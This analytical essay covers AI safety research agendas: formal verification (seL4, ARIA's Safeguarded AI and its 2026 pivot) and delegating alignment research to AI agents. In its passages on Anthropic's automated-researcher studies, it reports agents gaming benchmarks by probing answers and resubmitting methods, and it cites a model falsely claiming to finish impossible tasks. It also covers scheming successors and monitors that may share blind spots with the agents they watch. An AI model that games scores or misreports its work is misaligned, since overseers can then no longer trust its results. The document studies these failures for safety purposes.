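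Engineers have already verified real software, but it took a great deal of work. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009, Gerwin Klein's team reported a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. Eleven of those went into work specific to seL4, and the rest went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

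The team therefore wrote about 23 lines of proof for each line of code and verified about 435 lines per person-year. At that rate a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, even if the work grew only in proportion to the code. The team also assumed in the proof that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly.

HACMS, the DARPA programme led by Kathleen Fisher, put seL4 and other verified components into vehicles and paid hackers to attack them. In one helicopter test, the attackers started with control of part of the computer system and failed to reach the rest in six weeks. This is good evidence that verification can stop real attacks on software. It doesn't show that anyone can prove a helicopter won't crash, because the proofs didn't cover weather, engines or pilots.

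### Dickson's objections

In May 2024, Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to approaches like the gatekeeper. Some supporters had much more ambitious goals than those of HACMS. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, for example, wrote about machines that could be proved unable to make dangerous DNA.

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argued that nobody would get strong guarantees of this kind in the near term. He began by pointing out that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check software on the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but they didn't prove that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure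 only from 50% to about 40%.

He thought the most serious AI threats were too complex to model. He argued that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need measurements to start from, and a Google team had needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map one-millionth of a human brain.

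Dickson expected AI to help with finding proofs but much less with modelling and measurement. Experts had already spent millions of hours on these problems, so he doubted that more expert-level workers, human or artificial, would solve them quickly. Finally, he objected that someone who receives a proof about a machine must still confirm that the proof describes the machine they are using. A chatbot's users could not do this over the internet, and even a physical inspection might miss a hidden flaw.

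One reviewer called this a straw man, because the supporters had proposed proving narrower facts, such as that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. That reply works for a fixed list, but it doesn't cover dangerous sequences that nobody has listed, which may be the greater worry if AI can design new ones.

Omohundro answered that engineers can design software and machines to be verifiable, and that AI might soon make this much easier. He also said he was concentrating on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI, a more limited aim than proving that an AI will behave well everywhere.

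Another reader, who supported formal verification, drew a distinction that seems to settle much of the dispute. Proving that a program behaves as its designers intended, whatever anyone sends it, is realistic, but proving that it never harms something else is far harder. A sequence of ordinary requests from the program might trigger an unknown bug in an old database on the internet, and no specification could list all such possibilities. The original gatekeeper needed this harder kind of proof.

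Dalrymple had anticipated part of the criticism by choosing applications that scientists understood and could predict. Dickson's objections are weakest for these applications, because an engineer can measure a tank or a power line and add a safety margin. The objections apply most strongly to the theory of change, which depended on eventually defending humanity from rogue AI among unpredictable people and institutions. A successful power-grid project would have been useful, but it would not have answered Dickson's objections in the cases that mattered most. Even a sympathetic critic, Hatfield-Dodds, thought that many papers in the field substantially over-claimed (*Formal Verification is Overrated*, 2024).

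### What ARIA changed

The programme dropped the machine-learning call first. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same. He now expected that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop would arrive soon anyway.

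Applications were about to close, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select nobody. He mentioned this to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that they could. The chief executive agreed, and they cancelled the selection.

They saved £18 million, about 31% of the programme's budget, for other work. They also stopped late, after teams had spent months on proposals. Dalrymple could have published a stopping rule when the call opened, for example that ARIA would cancel the award if ordinary commercial models reached a stated score at finding proofs. Applicants would then have known the risk, and outsiders could have checked the decision.

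The reason for stopping also applies to some of the cancelled work better than the rest. AI companies already have reasons to make their systems better at mathematics and programming, which would help with finding proofs and writing models. They have much less reason to train networks that are easy to verify, which was part of the same technical area.

ARIA next dropped its planned second call for work on cyber-physical applications, in which software controls equipment such as power grids. Existing projects would continue to their planned end, and ARIA considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an earlier version of the programme page, these applications were meant to show a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than an ordinary chat service. But rapid progress in AI had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI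 might not be made openly available".

The reasoning is that a gatekeeper protects people only from systems that go through it. If anyone can obtain a dangerous system without going through a gatekeeper, protecting the likely targets becomes more urgent. Verified software helps protect them even if attackers ignore every safety agreement.

Ammann then replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. ARIA did not change the contracts, funding or objectives of the teams building the tools. By this time Fisher, who had led HACMS, was ARIA's chief executive.

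In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that a third expectation had failed, as an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. She therefore turned the programme towards "societal resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and failures. The £18 million went to the tools, and cybersecurity became the first application.

The three failed expectations concern the speed of AI progress, who would have access to dangerous systems, and whether countries would cooperate, not whether safety proofs are possible. Scientific and deontic sufficiency remain almost untested. At most, the evidence counts against the condition attached to model checking, which is that the method must be ready soon enough to attract a powerful coalition. Nobody got close to deploying the system davidad described, so his claim that a failure would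 show before deployment has had no real test either.

### The programme since May 2026

Ammann starts from the problem that AI now writes software much faster than people can check it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line scientific toolkit, a job estimated to take a person 2 to 17 weeks. At the rate achieved for the seL4 microkernel, verifying that much code would take about 37 person-years, though most of a toolkit is probably easier to verify than a microkernel.

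The programme is building open-source tools that would let many AI agents work on one large proof. A shared database would accept a change only if it came with a valid proof, and each agent would work on its own copy so none would have to wait for the others. The theorists still hope to create a common language for software, physical processes and neural networks. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases.

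When AI writes both the code and the proof, people mainly need to check the specification, which can omit something they need. For example, a firewall that blocks all traffic satisfies the requirement to drop every malformed packet, so the specification also has to require that the firewall lets legitimate traffic through. One part of the programme therefore develops ways to show people edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

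Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a first demonstration. The 2026 security call is broader and funds "blue teams" to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be impractical. The blue teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate "red team" attacks what they build. The first round closed on 1 July 2026. ARIA then began accepting proposals continuously, with quarterly reviews, before it had announced the first winners.

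The results published so far come mainly from preparatory work. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes, and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners. This is a sensible way to find out what customers need, but it doesn't yet prove that an AI system can manage a supply chain safely.

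### Narrowed or abandoned

ARIA said in 2025 that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. The table compares what happened to each part.

| Part of the plan | December 2022 | Early 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | One model, good enough to help end the acute risk period | Models of particular settings, which people can combine | A common modelling language remains a goal, but software comes first. |
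| Specification | Features that protect human survival | Limits on harm in each setting | Mostly security properties of software at first |
| Proof checking | A way to approve a very powerful policy | A way to approve AI controllers | The centre of the programme |
| Training verifiable AI | Essential | An £18 million project | Cancelled as a separate project. The tools should still support proofs about networks. |
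| Agreement between rival groups | Built into the system through bargaining | A global consensus on gatekeepers | No longer the main route to impact. Researchers still study how to combine people's preferences. |

The programme kept its toolkit and widened its range of uses to include software, hardware and scientific models, but it is no longer pursuing its original end state. In 2024, it aimed to prove that a powerful AI agent would act safely in its surroundings. In 2026, its first aim is to prove that a piece of software is secure, even if an untrusted AI wrote it. Cyber-physical control is still planned for later, but the programme is due to end in 2027, so it may do little of that work.

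This changes the goal rather than just narrowing it, because a secure firewall and a safe AI agent are different things. The firewall could prevent a great deal of damage from a hostile AI without making any AI less hostile. ARIA's decision to change the goal was reasonable once it stopped expecting countries to agree on gatekeepers, but supporters shouldn't count success on the new goal as progress on the old one. Ammann acknowledges that the programme also depends on alignment. It doesn't require anyone to trust AI agents blindly, but how much they can contribute depends on how reliable and steerable they are.

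Dividing the programme into separate parts made this change much less disruptive. ARIA could cancel the machine-learning award without rewriting the theorists' contracts, because proof checkers and modelling languages are useful whoever trains the AI. The early applications work could also finish and inform the tools. If ARIA had given the whole budget to one institution to build one gatekeeper, far less would have been reusable when the political assumptions failed.

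However, work that survives a change of goal may not be on the shortest path to the new goal. The theory team wants a language that can describe continuous physical systems with several kinds of uncertainty. Klein's team verified seL4 without such a language, and a firewall probably doesn't need one either. The theory still makes sense as a longer-term bet on power grids and medical devices, but if ARIA wanted only verified software by 2027, it would have to justify spending on the theory again.

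The security call could produce a clearer result than anything earlier in the programme. A team of ten working for eight weeks, or about 1.5 person-years, would verify roughly 670 lines at seL4's rate. If such a team verified 20,000 lines of comparable difficulty, and the red team couldn't break the proved properties, AI would have made the work about 30 times faster. A failure would also be informative, especially if the proofs held but attackers got in through something the specification had left out.

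## Leaving part of an agenda to AI researchers

ARIA's blue teams let AI search for proofs, but people still choose what to prove. Some researchers want to delegate far more, including the search for alignment methods. If AI systems could do most of that research, work that would take people decades might take a few years. AI researchers might finish even Soares's sequential steps sooner, although some experiments would still take as long to run.

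With this approach, people first need an AI researcher about as capable as a human one, and good reasons to trust its work, rather than having to work out for themselves how to align a superintelligence. The AI researcher would help them align a slightly more capable successor, which would help align the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a chain of safety assessments. At each step, people and the current system estimate the chance that the next system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and they deploy it only if that chance is low enough. Small risks add up over the chain. If each of ten handovers had an independent 95% chance of going well, all ten would go well only about 60% of the time.

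### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a plan of this kind. The company wanted to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years by first building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

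OpenAI divided the work on the first AI researcher into three jobs:

- Develop a training method that works on tasks people find hard to judge. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, and researchers would study how a model applies what it learned under supervision to tasks nobody can supervise.
- Validate the trained system by automating the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns in its internals.
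- Stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the methods catch the worst of them.

This was quite actionable for a long-horizon agenda. It also had a usable definition of success, because the team would have to produce evidence and arguments that convinced other machine-learning and safety researchers.

The team's best-known result, weak-to-strong generalization, came from the first of these jobs. People supervising a superhuman system would be weak teachers with a strong student, and nobody can yet run that experiment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model, trained on correct answers, in the people's place. A much larger model then learned from its labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do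 with perfect supervision, and calculated the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with perfect supervision − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the perfectly supervised copy 90%, the PGR is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. A student that only copied its teacher would get 0.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. When Burns and colleagues also encouraged the student to make confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. The results were much worse when the student had to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, and this was the most worrying setting because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. No method worked consistently across settings.

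The experiment may also be easier than the real problem. A future system will probably model human behaviour very well, so it could learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may not have been familiar with a small model's errors. GPT-4's training data also included a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well, but a superhuman system won't have examples of superhuman work to learn from. Burns and colleagues present their methods as evidence that progress is possible, not as something to deploy.

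### Why the team ended

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team after about ten of its planned 48 months. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources who knew the team's work, that OpenAI never provided the promised 20% and that its leaders repeatedly turned down requests for chips. According to OODA Loop, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with those leaders for quite some time about the company's core priorities.

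The research had produced a measurable problem, a partial solution and a clear account of where that solution fell short. It had not produced an automated researcher, but nobody should have expected one after ten months. So the team's end is very weak evidence about whether the plan was tractable. The plan failed mostly for organisational reasons. It needed a lot of computing power, which the company that controlled it also wanted for products.

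An assessor could have spotted this weakness in the announcement, which gave a total for four years but no schedule, so outsiders couldn't tell after six months whether OpenAI was behind. A promise of, say, 2% by December and 5% by the following June would have given the team and the public an early warning. A funder who backs a similar plan should ask who can take the resources away, and count keeping them as one of the things that has to go right for the plan to succeed.

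### AI agents take up the problem

Less than three years after the announcement, Leike and several colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem of weak-to-strong supervision to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The teacher and student were small open models, and their main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning four existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

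This is an impressive result on a problem where the simpler methods had failed, but the score overstates it. The agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, which let them keep whatever happened to score well. They also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could find the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and seeing whether its score rose. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

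Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on new kinds of data. One worked on mathematics and programming, and the other only on mathematics. When they tried a leading idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly. Even so, an assessor should count the 0.97 as success on one dataset and expect a lower score elsewhere.

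### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next study was broader and guarded better against cheating. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure, including deception, reward hacking, leaking private information, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

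For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and an AI monitor read their code before each run.

Chen and colleagues tested each method on three to five benchmarks. They measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. A method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on only one. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

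On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly did well when an automated auditor held conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their results did not generalise. Much of the success therefore came from the choice of measures, which people made.

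For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each person had published on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human method on all seven failures, passing it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150.

The comparison favours the agents because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the luckiest would score about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't call it a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, let agents search for methods, and then refine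 the best ones.

They also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But every run began with a review of the human literature, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. In one comparison, removing that review appeared to make the results noticeably worse.

A final experiment was closer to the chain of successors. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had worked directly to raise the audit score, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures.

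Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the monitor that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the same tricks that the agents missed in one another's work. The study also does not show whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.

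### Two rejected papers

The same model did badly on research without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for AI use, and additional money for computing. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version on the conference's 1-to-6 scale. The agent's papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

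The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nearly all of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected this work to go wrong. The agents' initial hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors, but they had trouble deciding what the results meant. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

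Both agents tested their most ambitious idea first, which looks like following the ordering rule, but their tests were so small that a good idea would often have failed them. Both then moved on to something weaker without an informative result, and a small test saves time only if it produces one.

The agents also made poor use of good criticism. A separate AI reviewer rejected every draft over many rounds and identified several of the faults that the human graders later considered most serious. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. None of the drafts was good, so it isn't clear whether the AI reviewer could recognise good work.

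Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The comparison with Anthropic's study isn't controlled, because Anthropic's agents had a leaderboard and a forum as well as a clear score. The comparison is still the best available evidence that success on measurable problems doesn't carry over to research that needs judgement.

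OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that the company now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline for solving the whole problem. The later date may be realistic, but an agenda that depends on it should include a plan for a delay.

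### What people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how this kind of delegation could fail. The milestone he considers is an "alignment MVP", an AI system that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He argues that people may need one because they might not be able to do enough research in time by themselves, especially on short timelines. He thinks they have a real chance of building one safely. The main obstacles are that people may be unable to evaluate the work, that the AI may be scheming against them, and that they may not devote enough time or money to the effort.

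Carlsmith's analysis depends most on the difference between empirical and conceptual research. In empirical research, an experiment can show that an idea was wrong. Conceptual research includes questions such as whether good behaviour in tests is evidence of good behaviour in a system that could take power. No one could safely run an experiment to settle this, so people have to judge the argument. Carlsmith recommends automating empirical work first, partly because the automated work could then help with the conceptual problems. For instance, agents could run thousands of experiments on different forms of debate, and people could use the most reliable form to examine a conceptual argument.

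Automation may still help AI developers more than safety researchers. A company can eventually check whether its research made a product more capable, at least by seeing whether customers pay for it, and it can recover from a mistake. An alignment researcher may have no safe way to do a similar final check.

Bowkis and colleagues make the distinction more precise. A task can lack a written standard and still be easy to supervise. Nobody can fully specify what makes a picture show a bus, but people judge such pictures very well. The dangerous tasks are those that people systematically misjudge. Some of these are part of work that looks purely empirical. For example, an agent that tests a model for deception has to choose which situations to try, how to read an ambiguous reply and what to leave out of its report.

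They also show how correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose people think there is an even chance that a new system is scheming, and agents produce ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at about 33%. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, since they have the same weights and training.

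Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to find than those of human researchers, even when the AI has no bad intentions. Developers train AI systems on human approval, which removes only the errors that people notice. Some mistakes will also be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is taking a test.

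The argument describes a risk but gives no estimate of its size. Current models provide some evidence for it. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible programming tasks in 29% of samples. People can catch that kind of lie fairly easily, but nobody knows how quickly errors that are harder to catch will become common.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth is more pessimistic about delegation. He thinks people's understanding of alignment limits what they can get from AI researchers, however capable those researchers become, because people still have to ask the right question and recognise a good answer. Someone who knows nothing about foundations can hire a builder but can't tell from the finished house whether it will crack in ten years. If Wentworth is right, people should keep working on theories such as natural abstraction, since what they learn will determine how much they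 can safely delegate.

The usual reply is that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Wen and colleagues report spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But each method had a score, so they already knew roughly which ones worked.

The people who graded the rejected papers could see at once what was wrong with them, which suggests that checking is quick. But the graders had also spent months on the same questions, and may have needed that experience to judge the answers. If people have to do the research themselves before they can check it, delegating it saves very little.

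Researchers could test this now by using tasks that are easy for an expert to judge and hard for anyone else, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Suppose non-experts spot 30% of the serious flaws in a set of papers, experts spot 90%, and non-experts who watch two AI systems debate each paper spot 80%. The debates would have closed 50 points of the 60-point gap, or 83%. That result would count against Wentworth's view, at least for problems that some human expert understands. If the debates barely helped, people would have a strong reason to delegate less and study more.

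### Dividing the work

A team can sort the parts of its agenda by asking how it would find out that an AI researcher's answer was wrong.

A team should hand part of its agenda to AI researchers if a mistake would show up before anyone relied on the result. A machine-checked proof is the clearest case. A benchmark can also be good enough if the team keeps a second test that the agents can't see or submit to. The team should limit its own attempts on that second test, or it will end up choosing the luckiest method.

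People should now do the parts of an agenda that will make later AI work checkable. These include writing specifications, building models with known flaws, designing hidden tests, finding out which forms of oversight improve human judgement, and learning enough about the problem to recognise a bad answer. These jobs are urgent because they need to be finished before the AI researchers arrive, and some can't be hurried.

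The team should drop a part of the agenda if AI systems will soon do it more cheaply and nobody needs the result before then. This was ARIA's reason for cancelling its machine-learning award. Suppose a project would take people two years from October 2026, while an automated researcher could finish it in a month. If OpenAI meets its target for building such a researcher, a team that waits will have the result by April 2028, six months before a team that starts in October 2026. If the target slips by more than six months, the team that waits will finish later. A team that can't risk that delay should keep a small version of the project going. Teams should also drop work that nobody could check and that wouldn't help anyone check anything else.

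The table applies the rule to three subproblems.

| Subproblem | Hand over | Do now | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model from giving in to users' false beliefs | The search for training methods | Write hidden tests based on real conversations, and repeat them after any further training. | Tuning methods by hand on small models |
| Detect an AI debater that holds back a strong argument | The search for detection methods, once there are models to test them on | Train debaters that hold back in known ways, and keep some of those ways secret from the agents. | Methods that people can score only by asking the debater whether it held back |
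| Combine many results into one estimate of risk | Repeating experiments and listing the assumptions that results share | Test ways of combining evidence on questions with known answers. | More papers that rely on an assumption many others already share |

The first subproblem is nearly ready to hand over, because Chen and colleagues' agents have already made progress on it. Even the better versions in one comparison closed less than a third of the gap on sycophancy, so the problem is not yet solved. People's main job is to keep the tests realistic as models improve.

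For the debater, the test models need to exist before the agents start work. Otherwise the agents will have nothing reliable to aim at and may produce a method that only looks convincing. Planted cases may again be unrealistically easy to detect. A team can partly check for this by having a separate group create the secret cases with a different technique. If detection falls from 90% on the familiar cases to 40% on the secret ones, the agents have probably learned to recognise the first technique.

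People should keep the final judgement on the third subproblem for now. They could give an AI system several hundred questions whose answers are now known, each with several overlapping pieces of evidence, and compare its estimates with what happened. About one in ten of the claims it rated 10% likely should have turned out true. A system that failed this test shouldn't write safety assessments. If it passed, it would deserve some trust on similar questions, but the chance that a superhuman system is scheming is a different kind of question, and nobody has a set of past answers to check those estimates against.
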